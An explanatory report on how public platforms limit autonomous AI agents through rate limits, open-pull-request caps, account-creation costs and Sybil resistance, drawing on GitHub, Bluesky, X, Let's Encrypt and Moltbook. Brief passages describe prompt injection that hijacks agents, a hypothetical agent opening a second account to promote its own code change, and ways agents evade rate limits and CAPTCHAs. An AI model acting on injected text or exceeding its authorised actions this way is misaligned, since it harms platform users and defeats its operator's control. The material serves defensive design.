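# Limiting autonomous AI agents on public platforms: rate limits, account creation and adjustable permissions

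## What platforms can limit and why agents strain the old limits

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by taking actions, such as posting a message or calling a programming interface, without a person approving each one. Agents now act on public platforms, meaning online services where strangers can open accounts and act in view of others. These include social networks, sites that host software code, and the registries from which programmers download packages. Companies designed most of these services, and the limits on their use, for people. An agent can post, comment, submit code and register accounts faster and more cheaply than a person can, so platforms, agent developers and researchers have begun to rework those limits. Their methods include caps on the rate of action, barriers to opening accounts, a single allowance for everything one person or company runs,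 limits on how far content spreads, and permissions that shrink when an account looks risky.

### Agents, operators, accounts and keys

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. Agents act through software called "tools", which let them fetch a web page or click a button, for example. In the paper, the "user" is whoever issues the initial request, and this may be another agent. For example, a chatbot that consults a medical agent is the medical agent's user. Because agents can be users of other agents, the user is a less useful basis for limits than the operator, the person or organisation that runs one or more agents, possibly thousands, and must answer for them.

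An account is a platform's record of a participant, with a name, a history and a set of permissions. People usually prove that an account is theirs with a password. A program usually presents an access key (or access token), a secret string that the platform's software accepts as proof of identity, and whoever holds the key can act as the account. Tran (2026) points out in *Lessons from Moltbook* that an attacker with an agent's valid token could edit or delete its posts and plant malicious instructions. An account or key usually corresponds to one person when the user is human, but an agent operator may hold many accounts, and a stranger may hold the key to any of them. Platforms mostly count actions by account, key or internet address because their software can observe those, although they would like to restrain the operator.

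Many agents work inside a person's existing account. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes them as account-level proxies, which read messages, compare offers or fill in forms within the account holder's permission and gain no independent right to enter the platform. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the technical definition of an agent does not require it to be a legal person, and cites Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh's point that nobody has yet built the identity and registration infrastructure for agents. Hadfield and Koh describe two models of accountability. One ties each agent to a legally responsible human, and the other gives the agent legal personhood, with assets that can satisfy a court judgment. Limits on output fit more easily with the first model, because an operator can copy an agent at will, which makes the agent an awkward unit to count.

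### Output as a product of factors

A simple identity organises the possible limits:

total output = number of accounts × actions per account per day × days active

It holds exactly when the middle term is an average over all accounts and days. Multiplying by the average audience per action gives the number of times people encounter the output, which matters more than the number of actions for spam or propaganda.

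| Factor | Limits that bound it | How an operator may compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | Barriers to registration; limits on agents copying themselves | Buy or steal existing accounts |
| Actions per account per day | Rate limits; caps on submissions pending at once | Open more accounts |
| Accounts × actions per day | One allowance per operator | Hide that the accounts share an operator |
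| Days active | Suspension; keys that expire; permissions that tighten as risk rises | Keep each account inconspicuous |
| Audience per action | Caps on forwarding; reduced reach for new accounts | Post where the audience is already large |

The number of posts an operator can make depends on the rate limit, how long each account survives and how many accounts the operator has, so limiting only one of these does not limit the total. Suppose a platform allows 20 posts a day and an account survives for 30 days. Each account then yields at most 600 posts, and an operator who wants 600,000 needs 1,000 accounts, which cost $100 at 10 cents each. If the platform raises the price of an account to $1, the operator pays $1,000. Catching accounts after three days instead of 30 also raises the cost to $1,000, because the operator then needs 10,000 accounts at 10 cents each. Doing both raises it to $10,000.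 In general, if an account costs c, may act r times a day and lasts d days, each action costs the operator at least c/(r × d) in accounts alone. A rate limit therefore deters very little when accounts are nearly free, as does a high account price when each account can post without limit.

The identity counts actions but doesn't measure how much harm each one does. A single malicious software package may do more harm than a million dull comments, and no cap on volume will stop the first upload.

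### What the older limits took for granted

Platforms had rate limits and registration hurdles long before agents, and these worked tolerably because human habits already limited much of what users did. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for controlling agents by their accumulated risk, says conventional access control assumes that most users act in good faith, that auditing and real-world consequences deter the rest, and that people act at a limited rate. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for the web as a whole, where site owners assumed that a visitor was one individual acting at human speed, for personal purposes and with some accountability. Both lists are arguments about design, and neither team measured the assumptions, but each assumption is easy to check against what agents do.

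Speed is the most obvious thing for a platform to limit. A daily cap set for people can be generous because hardly anyone comes near it, and it mainly serves to stop crude scripts. An agent can run just below the same cap every day, so the cap becomes its normal level of use.

Human fatigue also used to limit fake accounts. Tran observes that troll farms and older bots depended on human labour or brittle automation to keep posting and adapting quickly enough to seem real. A language model can write the varied replies that once needed a paid writer, and can keep doing so for weeks without fatigue.

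Fear of consequences is still a limit, but a weaker one. Agents "are not themselves deterred by real-world consequences", as Du and colleagues write, but their operators can lose an account, a job or a lawsuit. Those operators can be hard to find because, as Tran warns, one operator can cheaply start a fleet of agents and deny owning it. Even an honest search may fail. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that when an agent picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of others on a platform for agents, the conduct may be untraceable to any single person's choices.

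The tedium of opening a new account also deters people who have lost one. They must fill in a form, confirm an address and solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for humans and hard for software. Bandara and colleagues describe the CAPTCHA as treating human biological capability as the access credential. Once software can do all of this, the user pays a small computing bill instead of doing the tedious work.

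Users' good faith has probably changed least. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, still says that most contributions are made in good faith. But an operator's good intentions now do less to prevent harm, because the operator of an agent no longer chooses each action.

Some platforms and their suppliers have responded by blocking automated visitors. Bandara and colleagues report that in July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of global internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers unless a site permits them. They object that site owners block personal agents, search crawlers, training crawlers and malicious bots alike because they cannot tell them apart. They propose that sites rate-limit agents by default and block only malicious behaviour. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) notes that platforms now have practically unlimited discretion to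 block agents, and argues that restrictions should address concrete harms. The case for rate limits over bans is good for agents that read pages, which Bandara and colleagues mostly discuss. It needs more care for agents that post, because other people's attention is limited and many accounts can exhaust it even if each posts at a modest rate.

### Creation and review on GitHub

GitHub has published the fullest figures on this strain. Contributors there propose changes to a project through pull requests, which a maintainer, someone with the right to alter the project, reviews and merges or rejects. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge over 90 million a month. heise online's *GitHub* reports the company's 2025 figure as 43 million a month, so most of the rise is recent. These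 counts include contributions made with and without agents.

GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), found that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that all pull requests rose from roughly 108 million a month to at most 275 million, and that detectable agents supplied somewhat over half of the increase. The true share may be higher, because GitHub treats the agent use it detects as a minimum.

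Merge counts don't show whether pull requests are being created faster than people can review them, because a merged request has already left the queue. GitHub's argument also assumes that reviewing a pull request still takes a person about as long as it ever did. The company offers no measurement for this, but it is plausible, and agents' requests are if anything more work to read, since 87% of them change several files, compared with 79% of other requests. However, a Japanese summary of the annual report, @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, says that developers merged 90% of agent-started requests within two weeks in September, up from 83% in February, while the figure for other requests stayed near 86%. So agents' work is not piling up unmerged on the platform as a whole.

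The most likely explanation for this apparent conflict is that many of these requests come from developers who run agents on their own projects, where no stranger has to read the result. The queue builds up where outsiders send work to volunteers. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a widely used tool for installing software, told GitHub that enthusiastic users had long submitted many requests that needed nearly identical review, and that AI accelerated this. GitHub's figures may also understate how many requests are unwanted, because its annual report excludes spam and identifiable bots.

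An action that costs an agent's operator almost nothing can be expensive for the platform, even when no human looks at it. Kumari reports in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that, according to GitHub, each upload of code can set off thousands of further reads by automated testing and scanning systems. Monthly commits (the individual saved changes that make up uploads) rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 7.4 billion in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*.

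### Four sources of trouble

Excess output can come from an operator who wants it. Spammers and propagandists want it, and they will work around any limit that costs less to evade than the campaign is worth. Some of Homebrew's enthusiasts also want it. They mean well, but they don't have to review the output themselves. They may resent a cap, but few will buy a hundred accounts to escape it.

An agent can flood a platform by mistake. It might misread a slow response as a failure and post the same comment repeatedly all night, and its operator may learn of it only from complaints.

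Harm can also come from an agent that someone else has hijacked through prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in a web page, post or file, and the agent's model treats them as commands when it reads them. Tran cites an assessment that flagged 506 such attacks in the first 72 hours of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and says researchers traced most of the activity they observed to one malicious actor. The attacker may gain whatever permissions the agent already had, and each resulting action may look harmless. In an example from Du and colleagues, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly, which keeps the service down even though every restart is permitted.

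An agent can also exceed its instructions without being confused or hijacked. For example, an agent told to get a code change accepted might open a second account to argue for the change, which would serve the goal but would be a step the operator never authorised.

In the last three cases the operator could lose the account, their reputation or money, so they have reason to welcome a limit set well above the intended use. A cooperative operator will leave the limit switched on, which makes it far easier to enforce. It still has to be enforced outside the model, because injected text that can redirect an agent can also override a written instruction to post less. An agent that opens accounts on its own initiative also evades a per-account cap, as a spammer would, whatever its operator wants.

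### Three places to enforce a limit

A platform can refuse an action, and its limits apply to both hostile and careless operators. Its staff can examine what an account posts, how fast, from which addresses and to what audience, and can compare it with every other account on the service. They usually cannot read the operator's instructions or follow the agent to other sites, and they may not know that an account belongs to an agent. Even within one service, what a limit catches depends on where the platform counts activity. GitHub acknowledges, for example, that a cap on each project does not stop someone who submits to hundreds of projects at once.

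The agent's own software, or the company that provides its model, can observe nearly the opposite of what a platform can. Du and colleagues' monitor intercepts every action the agent proposes before it takes effect. The surrounding system also has the user's request, so it can compare the agent's actions with what the operator asked for across every site the agent visits. A model provider can detect the same campaign across several customers. Neither can observe how other people receive the output or what a rival provider's agents are doing. The greater weakness is that this monitoring depends on the operator's consent. An operator who wants to send spam can remove the monitor, or run a freely downloadable model on private machines where no provider is watching.

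Cloud and payment companies are further removed from an agent's activity than platforms are. A cloud company knows who rents its machines, how many and for how long, and a payment company knows which card paid for a thousand accounts. These records can link accounts that appear unrelated on a platform, and they are closely tied to the operator's legal identity. They reveal little about conduct, since a rented server that runs a spam campaign may look much like one that runs a shop. A supplier's main way to intervene is to cut off service, which also stops the customer's legitimate work.

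None of the three parties can usually link an action to both the instruction behind it and the person who paid for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists attributing actions to particular agents and people as one function that shared infrastructure would serve, along with shaping agents' interactions and detecting and remedying harm. Without attribution, each party limits what it can count itself, which for a platform is mostly accounts.

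## How rate limits work

A rate limit caps how many actions an account, network address or operator may take in a given period. To enforce one, a platform's server keeps a small record for each account. When a request arrives, the server checks the record, allows or refuses the request, and then updates the record. Methods differ in what they store, which affects how large a burst an agent can send and how long it must then wait. Suppose a platform wants to limit each account to about 60 posts an hour.

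### Fixed and sliding windows

The simplest method, the fixed window, divides time into blocks such as clock hours. The server stores the start time of the current block and a count of the requests it has allowed in that block. If a new block has begun when a request arrives, the server resets the count to zero. If the count is below the limit, for example 60, the server allows the request and adds one to the count. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

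An agent can exceed the limit at the boundary between blocks. It can send 60 posts in the last ten seconds before 11:00 and 60 more in the first ten seconds after. The server assigns half of them to each hour, so it allows all 120, twice the hourly limit, within 20 seconds. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) identifies this as the method's weakness. People seldom time their posts to the turn of the hour, but an agent can do so with a simple timer.

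A rolling window has no boundary to exploit. The server stores the time of every request it accepts, deletes times more than an hour old, and allows a new request only if fewer than 60 remain, so no 60-minute period can contain more than 60 posts. This method needs more memory than fixed windows. Guan calculates that a million users with a limit of 100 requests each would take 800 MB, compared with 16 MB for fixed windows. Guan's version also sets a minimum gap between requests, so an agent cannot send its whole allowance in one second.

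Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, describes an approximation Cloudflare adopted that uses less memory because it stores only two counts. The server assumes that requests in the previous block arrived evenly and adds the share that would still fall inside the window to the current block's count. Suppose the limit is 50 requests a minute, and a client made 42 in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The server estimates its rate as 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit. When Cloudflare tested the method in 2017 on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, it wrongly allowed or refused 0.003% of them.

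That test used ordinary traffic, but an agent that knows the rule can deliberately space its posts unevenly. With a limit of 60 an hour, it could send 60 posts just before a new clock hour starts, then one a minute as the estimate of its earlier posts shrinks. It would send nearly 120 posts within 60 minutes, though never more than 60 in a single burst.

Simultaneous requests are also a problem for any of these counts. If two servers both read a count of 59 before either records a new post, both will allow a post, and an agent can send hundreds of requests at once. Guan prevents this by combining the check and the update into one operation that no other request can interrupt.

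### Token buckets

A token bucket sets the size of a burst separately from the long-run average. Each account has a notional bucket that holds at most B tokens and refills at r tokens an hour. These tokens are units of allowance and have nothing to do with access tokens. Each post costs one. The server stores the number of tokens and the time of its last update, and when a request arrives it calculates:

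tokens = min(B, tokens + r × elapsed time)

If the result is at least one, the server removes a token and allows the post. Otherwise it refuses the post and removes nothing. The "min" caps an idle account at B tokens, so an account that posts nothing for a month cannot then make a month's worth of posts at once.

Suppose B is 10 and r is 50 an hour. An account with a full bucket can send 10 posts at once, after which it gains a token every 72 seconds. If it then stays silent for six minutes, it can send five more.

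In any period of length T, the account can take at most B + rT actions, because it starts with at most B tokens, gains at most rT, and spends one on each action. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives a formal proof. With these numbers, the bound is 60 posts in any hour and 10 + 50 × 24 = 1,210 in any day. The average rate is at most r + B/T, so the burst allowance can raise the average a great deal over a few minutes but hardly at all over a month.

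| Method | What the server stores per account | Most posts within seconds | Most posts in any hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 60 an hour | A count and a start time | 120 | 120 |
| Rolling window, 60 an hour | Up to 60 timestamps | 60 | 60 |
| Sliding-window estimate, 60 an hour | Two counts | 60 | Just under 120 |
| Token bucket, B = 10, r = 50 an hour | A number of tokens and a timestamp | 10 | 60 |

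A platform can also apply two buckets to an account at once. A small bucket that refills quickly limits the peak rate, while a larger one that refills slowly limits the average.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues the certificates websites use for encrypted connections, changed methods because the penalty for mistakes was too heavy under its old windows. Frank (2025), in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates*, explains that most of these windows lasted a week, so a subscriber whose software repeated the same request could use up the allowance in moments and then be blocked for days. A malfunctioning agent would get its operator blocked in the same way. In 2022 the engineers let subscribers regain requests gradually under one of the limits, which cut the wait to about 1.4 days. They later moved to an algorithm that is mathematically equivalent to a token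 bucket but stores only one timestamp, the time when the next request would be on schedule.

A rate limit that refills steadily doesn't stop software that keeps failing indefinitely at a permitted pace. Frank reports that nearly half of all certificate orders came from clients that almost never succeeded, often because their domain had expired. Let's Encrypt now counts consecutive failures for each pair of account and domain and pauses the pairs that keep failing.

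### Charging more for some actions

Bluesky, a social network, weights actions by type rather than counting them all equally. Under its *Rate Limits*, creating a record counts as 3 points, updating one as 2 and deleting one as 1, and an account may use 5,000 points an hour and 35,000 a day. At 3 points each, an account can create at most 1,666 records an hour and 11,666 a day. An account that creates records at full speed reaches its daily limit in 35,000 / 5,000 = 7 hours. Spread evenly over 24 hours, the daily limit allows about one new record every 7.4 seconds.

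Bluesky counts points for each record changed, so an agent cannot use fewer points by combining many changes into one request. Deleting a post does not restore the points used to create it. Creating and then deleting a post uses 4 points in total, so an agent can do this at most 1,250 times an hour.

The number of points an action uses depends on the type of database operation, not on the action's effect on other people. A "like" creates a new record, so it uses 3 points, the same as an unwanted reply to a stranger. A platform more concerned with protecting users' attention than its databases could deduct 1 point for a like and 20 for a reply to someone who does not follow the account. A token bucket can handle this easily, since the server can remove more tokens for some actions than for others.

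### Choosing the level

To set a rate limit, a platform can rank the accounts it believes are human by daily activity and put the cap above nearly all of them. If 10 million people post on a given day, a cap at the 99.9th percentile stops 10,000 of them, and a cap at the 99.99th stops 1,000. The higher cap spares 9,000 people, but it also raises the limit for every agent.

Bluesky took its most active human users into account when it set its rate limit. Its announcement, *Rate Limits, PDS Distribution v3, and More*, states that the aim was to constrain spammy bots without affecting any human users. The limit allows an account to create a record every 7.4 seconds all day and night, which few people could do. It therefore mainly restrains crude bots, such as those that like every post on the network. An agent that writes 500 replies a day is far below the limit.

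In May 2026, X (formerly Twitter) set a much lower limit for unverified accounts, of 50 original posts and 200 replies a day. As recently as May 5, every account could publish 2,400 posts a day, according to heise's *X*. Accounts were also limited to 50 posts per half hour, according to Roboin Blog's *Can you only post 50 times a day on X?* (2026), so an unverified account's daily limit for original posts now equals the old half-hour limit. Unlike Bluesky's limit, the new one restricts some human users.

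X says its limits relieve strain on its servers and reduce downtime and error pages. It gives this reason for its limits in general, and none specifically for the cut. Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day* suggests that the change may be part of X's campaign against spam and bots, and notes that it also gives people more reason to pay. Load alone doesn't explain well why X exempts subscribers, since their posts presumably take as much work to serve as anyone else's.

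The exemption makes the cap less effective at limiting agents. "Verified" on X now means that the account pays for a subscription with a checkmark, and X no longer checks whether the person is authentic, according to heise. In India such a subscription costs 427 rupees a month on the web, according to Kumari's *X introduces posting limits for unverified users*. X has not clearly stated what limit subscribers now face, but its help page still lists 2,400 updates a day. If that figure applies to them, an operator who posts at the maximum pays less than a hundredth of a rupee per post.

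### What happens at the limit

When an agent exceeds a limit, a web server usually answers with the status code 429, "Too Many Requests". *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defined the code for the internet's standards body. The response should include an explanation of the problem and may include a Retry-After field, which specifies how long the agent should wait. A server may also drop the connection without answering, because replying to every request in a flood uses resources.

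With a token bucket, the server can calculate the wait exactly. If the account in the earlier example has a quarter of a token left, it must wait 54 seconds for the other three quarters. X advises developers to check when the limit resets, wait until then, and use exponential backoff if needed, which means lengthening the pause after each failed attempt. An agent's developer can build these steps into the software that sends the requests, so that following them doesn't depend on the language model's judgment.

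According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, waiting and retrying may not fix a billing or quota error, even when the response includes a Retry-After field. An agent that works through a website's ordinary screens may get even less information. Roboin Blog describes a test in which a free X account reached 50 posts and received a message that began "Something went wrong". An agent could easily mistake this for a temporary fault and keep trying.

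*Token Bucket Rate Limiting* lists three treatments for excess network traffic: delay it, drop it, or mark it for lower priority. A social network could similarly hold a post until the account is allowed to post again, reject it, or publish it to fewer people. Some X users told reporters that the site had moved their posts to drafts, which is close to a delay. A platform that delays posts also has to cap the queue, because an agent that writes faster than the permitted rate will lengthen it indefinitely.

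### Caps on open items

A rate limit renews with time, whether or not anyone has dealt with earlier submissions. This suits a server that finishes most requests in milliseconds, but not a volunteer who is two weeks behind. An open-item cap limits how many submissions one account may have pending at once. Guan describes a similar tool for computers, the concurrent limiter, which caps operations in progress, such as file uploads.

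GitHub introduced a cap on open pull requests in June 2026 (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). A project's maintainers choose how many pull requests each outside contributor may have open at once in its repository, where the code is stored. A contributor who reaches the maximum must close one or have one merged before opening another. People with write access, meaning permission to change the code directly, are exempt. According to GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository*, maintainers can also exempt up to 100 trusted contributors by adding them to a bypass list, which gives them no other permission. Drafts do not count toward the cap, so a contributor can prepare any number of changes before asking for review.

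GitHub counts pull requests opened by an AI agent towards the user's limit, whether the agent is Copilot, its own coding assistant, or another company's. Someone who runs five agents through one account therefore gets one allowance for all five and has to choose which of the agents' changes to submit. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, told GitHub that the cap had made maintainers want to review pull requests again. GitHub has offered testimonials like this one but no comparison of pull request queues before and after the cap.

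Since August, GitHub has let organisations set the pull request cap centrally for all their repositories (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Another new setting allows only people with write access to open issues, which are bug reports and requests (*GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues*, Visual Studio Magazine, 2026). GitHub is also developing a cap on open issues.

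Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, converts a cap on open items into a rate. In a queue that is stable over the long run:

average number open = average arrivals per day × average days open

Suppose a repository limits each outside contributor to 3 open pull requests, and pull requests stay open for 5 days on average. A contributor who always has 3 pull requests open submits an average of 3 / 5 = 0.6 a day. Outside contributors can sustain a higher rate only if their requests close faster.

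The limit therefore depends on how quickly the maintainers work. If they fall behind and the mean rises to 30 days, the contributor's maximum drops to one pull request every ten days. This protects the maintainers but also holds back careful contributors, whom maintainers can exempt by adding them to the bypass list. GitHub plans to exempt people automatically if they have already had a pull request merged in the repository, have an old enough account or belong to the organisation.

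The contributor can change the mean too. An agent that closes each of its pull requests after an hour, merged or not, can submit 3 × 24 = 72 a day without exceeding the cap. The maintainers' queue would stay short, but each new pull request might notify them or trigger automated tests. Adding a rate limit to the cap would prevent this.

The larger gap is that the limit applies to each repository separately. A contributor who keeps 3 pull requests open in each of 200 repositories has 600 open at once and, if each stays open for 5 days, submits 120 a day. Each project receives only 0.6 a day, so no maintainer can tell from their own queue that anything is unusual. GitHub is exploring trust signals, rate limits and other controls that would work across repositories. The organisation-level setting probably doesn't solve the problem even within one organisation, because GitHub presents it as a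 way to apply the same policy to every repository and doesn't mention adding up a contributor's pull requests across them.

### What to count

GitHub's gap exists because the platform counts separately for each combination of user and repository. Every rate limit requires a similar choice of what to count, which Nottingham and Fielding leave to whoever runs the server. An operator who controls N of the counted units can take up to N × (B + rT) actions in a period T. The limit therefore caps the operator's total output only if something else caps N.

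Most platforms count actions by account, so an agent and its owner share one limit when they use the same account. X counts actions from phones, the website and other companies' applications together, so users cannot raise their limit by adding an agent. But a malfunctioning agent can use up the day's posts and leave its owner unable to publish.

Counting requests by access key lets a platform slow one faulty agent without slowing the same operator's other agents. But if an account can create unlimited keys, the keys also need a shared cap.

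When visitors have not signed in, a platform often has little except their network address to count requests by. Bluesky limits password resets and new accounts by address, but it limits sign-ins by account, which makes sense if the aim is to stop someone from using many addresses to guess one account's password. It allows 100 new accounts per address every five minutes, or up to 28,800 a day, so the limit stops only the crudest mass registration.

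Counting IP addresses is also a poor way to count people. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, explains that internet providers short of addresses put hundreds or even thousands of customers behind one, most commonly in Africa and parts of Asia. Website owners using Cloudflare's tools rate-limited these shared addresses three times as often as others, even though bots made up a smaller share of their traffic on average (7%, against 13.1% for other addresses). The shared addresses were probably limited more often because the ordinary activity of many people was added together. An operator who rents 1,000 addresses, by contrast, gets a separate allowance for each one.

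Counting by operator comes closest to measuring what a platform wants to limit. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets caps for each customer organisation. An AI company can do this fairly easily because customers have to identify themselves to pay, but its caps limit calls to its own models, not what an agent then posts elsewhere. A social network with free accounts usually has no comparable record of who operates them.

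A platform that cannot identify its users can base its rate limits on something scarce instead. Let's Encrypt did not ask for contact details or a verified email address when it launched, so it could not tell subscribers apart. It limited certificates for each registered domain, such as example.co.uk, because, as Frank explains, these domains are in limited supply and cost money. Creating a thousand subdomains under one domain did not raise the limit, so a subscriber who wanted twice the allowance had to buy a second domain.

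## Making new accounts costly

Let's Encrypt could rely on the price of registered domains to keep subscribers from multiplying their allowances, but a social network with free registration needs another way to make accounts scarce. It can require something that is hard to supply a thousand times, such as a phone number, a payment or a recommendation from an existing member. Operators can buy most of these, so the requirements mainly raise the price of an account, by amounts that vary widely.

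### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one party defeats a per-account rule by controlling many accounts. Douceur introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which discusses networks where strangers' computers store files for one another and keep several copies in case a machine fails. If one machine poses as several, it may hold every copy of a file.

Douceur distinguishes an entity, an actual participant, from an identity, which is how a participant appears to others. On a public platform, the operator is the entity and the account is the identity. Without a trusted authority, two entities can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. For example, a platform could send each new account a random number y and ask for two values, x and z, that make a standard hash function of x, y and z produce a result ending in n binary zeros.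 The registrant has to find x and z by trial and error, and each additional zero doubles the expected work. The platform can check the answer in one step.

If a platform requires a computational puzzle to be solved for each new account, an operator whose computers are ρ times as powerful as the weakest legitimate user's device can open ρ accounts in the time that device takes to open one. Harder puzzles don't reduce this advantage, because the platform has to keep them solvable on the weakest device.

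Even that bound holds only if the platform tests every account at the same time. If it tests accounts as they register, one machine can solve the puzzles for any number of accounts, one after another. Most registration checks have this weakness, since people join at different times. A platform can avoid it by repeating the demand. In Douceur's example, a verifier gives each identity a large amount of data to store and periodically asks for excerpts, but this would use up most of an honest participant's disk. Charging a monthly subscription is another way to repeat the demand.

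Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic conditions. A social network has a central authority, since one company approves every account, but the company usually knows nothing about a stranger who registers. It therefore relies on phone companies, card issuers and governments, which know more. Douceur warns that this protection can disappear if the outside authority changes its practices for unrelated reasons.

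### Moltbook's open registration

Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 with almost no barrier to registration. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop because the site did not limit the rate of registration. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* reports that Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts using a single agent. Fortune (2026) later gave his total as 1 million. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he also said he could register a million in minutes. Even 500,000 is a third of the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook advertised at the time.

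Wiz also found that Moltbook had left its database exposed. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners for those 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, though the typical owner probably had far fewer. If the total included Nagli's test accounts, the remaining agents averaged 59 per owner using his lower figure and 29 using his higher one. Many agents were also idle. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found about 185,000 that had posted or commented, or 11 per owner.

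Suppose Moltbook had limited each agent to one post every 30 minutes. An agent could then post 48 times a day, and the owner of 88 agents could post 4,224 times. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), Moltbook accumulated about 2.36 million posts in its first 61 days, or about 38,800 a day. Ten owners with 88 agents each could have exceeded that daily average without breaking the limit. Nagli's 500,000 accounts could have made 24 million posts a day.

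In practice, no such limit restrained Moltbook's busiest accounts. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) found that two accounts, probably run by the same operator, flooded the site on 31 January, when posting peaked at 4,999 posts in one minute. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) states that Moltbook had no rate limits to prevent this. The flood may instead have bypassed a limit, because until early on 1 February outsiders could write directly to the database, where a limit in the site's software might not apply.

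Closing that hole did not end the flooding. Moltbook went offline and restarted on 3 February, and two days later four coordinated accounts made over 118,000 comments in a day. Li reports that their share of all comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5% after the platform intervened. In the 15-day period studied in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), the most prolific author made 6,384 posts, or about 426 a day, almost nine times what a limit of one post every half hour would allow. Researchers who collected data from Moltbook encountered a limit of about 100 requests a minute, which would still allow a program 144,000 requests a day.

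Moltbook asked people to claim their agents. Under the homepage instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, a person sent the agent to the site, the agent signed up and returned a claim link, and the person posted on X to verify ownership. This gave Moltbook a record of which X account had claimed which agent. Claiming didn't make agents scarce, because an agent signed up before anyone claimed it, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional. One human account could also control hundreds of agents, according to Li. A claim also didn't show who was posting, since the exposed database contained the agents' access keys.

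The claim step could have restricted mass registration more if Moltbook had required it and limited the number of agents per owner. With a limit of three, the 17,000 owners could have run at most 51,000 agents, and Nagli would have needed about 167,000 X accounts to register 500,000 agents.

### Email addresses and CAPTCHAs

To pass an email check, a registrant supplies an address and opens a link that the platform sends there. Software can do both. An operator who buys one domain can create any number of addresses under it and use each to register an account. A platform could count all the addresses under an unfamiliar domain as one, but it can't do that for a public mail service with millions of users, so there it depends on the mail company's own registration checks.

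An operator can get past a CAPTCHA by giving it to a language model or paying a person to solve it. In early February, Moltbook introduced a puzzle meant to admit software rather than people. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes instructions for passing a version of it. When the site requires verification of a post or comment, the agent receives an arithmetic problem written in words, with stray symbols mixed in. It must remove the symbols, find the two numbers and the operation, and return the answer to two decimal places within five minutes. The site suspends an account that fails ten times.

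According to 10a Labs, people can get past Moltbook's CAPTCHA by hand or with a language model and then post with a script. The company gives no pass rate, but it would matter a great deal if accounts had to take the test repeatedly. If failures accumulate over an account's life and the tenth ends it, an agent that answers 99% of challenges correctly will last for 10 / 0.01 = 1,000 challenges on average. That is three weeks at 48 posts a day with a challenge for each post. An agent that answers 90% correctly will last for about 100 challenges, or two days. A repeated puzzle can therefore shorten an account's life as well as raise its cost, but it removes agents with weak models, which are not necessarily the ones that send spam.

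### Phone numbers

Many platforms require registrants to enter a code sent by text message. Each registration needs access to a working phone number, which an operator can rent for a few minutes. Vendors keep thousands of SIM cards, the chips that connect phones to a network, and sell the codes they receive.

Text-message verification is the barrier with the best price data. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the daily price of verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The averages below cover the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

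| Country or platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 |
| TikTok and LinkedIn, worldwide | $0.11 |
| X and Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 |
| Meta, worldwide | $0.08 |

Verifying the 167,000 accounts in the Moltbook example would cost about $16,700 at the average price for X. That would deter a prankster but probably not a well-funded campaign.

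Verification codes are cheap partly because vendors use each SIM card many times. Anton Dek, one of the researchers, says that one card can serve hundreds of platforms, so a vendor can recover the card's cost by selling codes for popular services and then sell codes for the rest. A platform that accepts each number only once still takes little account of the number's use elsewhere, so the operator pays only a fraction of the card's price.

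When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts with purchased codes, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. They attribute much of the difference to virtual numbers, which companies sell in bulk for business use and which many platforms can now recognise. If a buyer has to pay for failures too, the cost per account is the price of a code divided by the success rate. An 8-cent code would then cost 38 cents per account from the first vendor and at most 9 cents from the second. A failed attempt may also lead the platform to ban the operator's network address.

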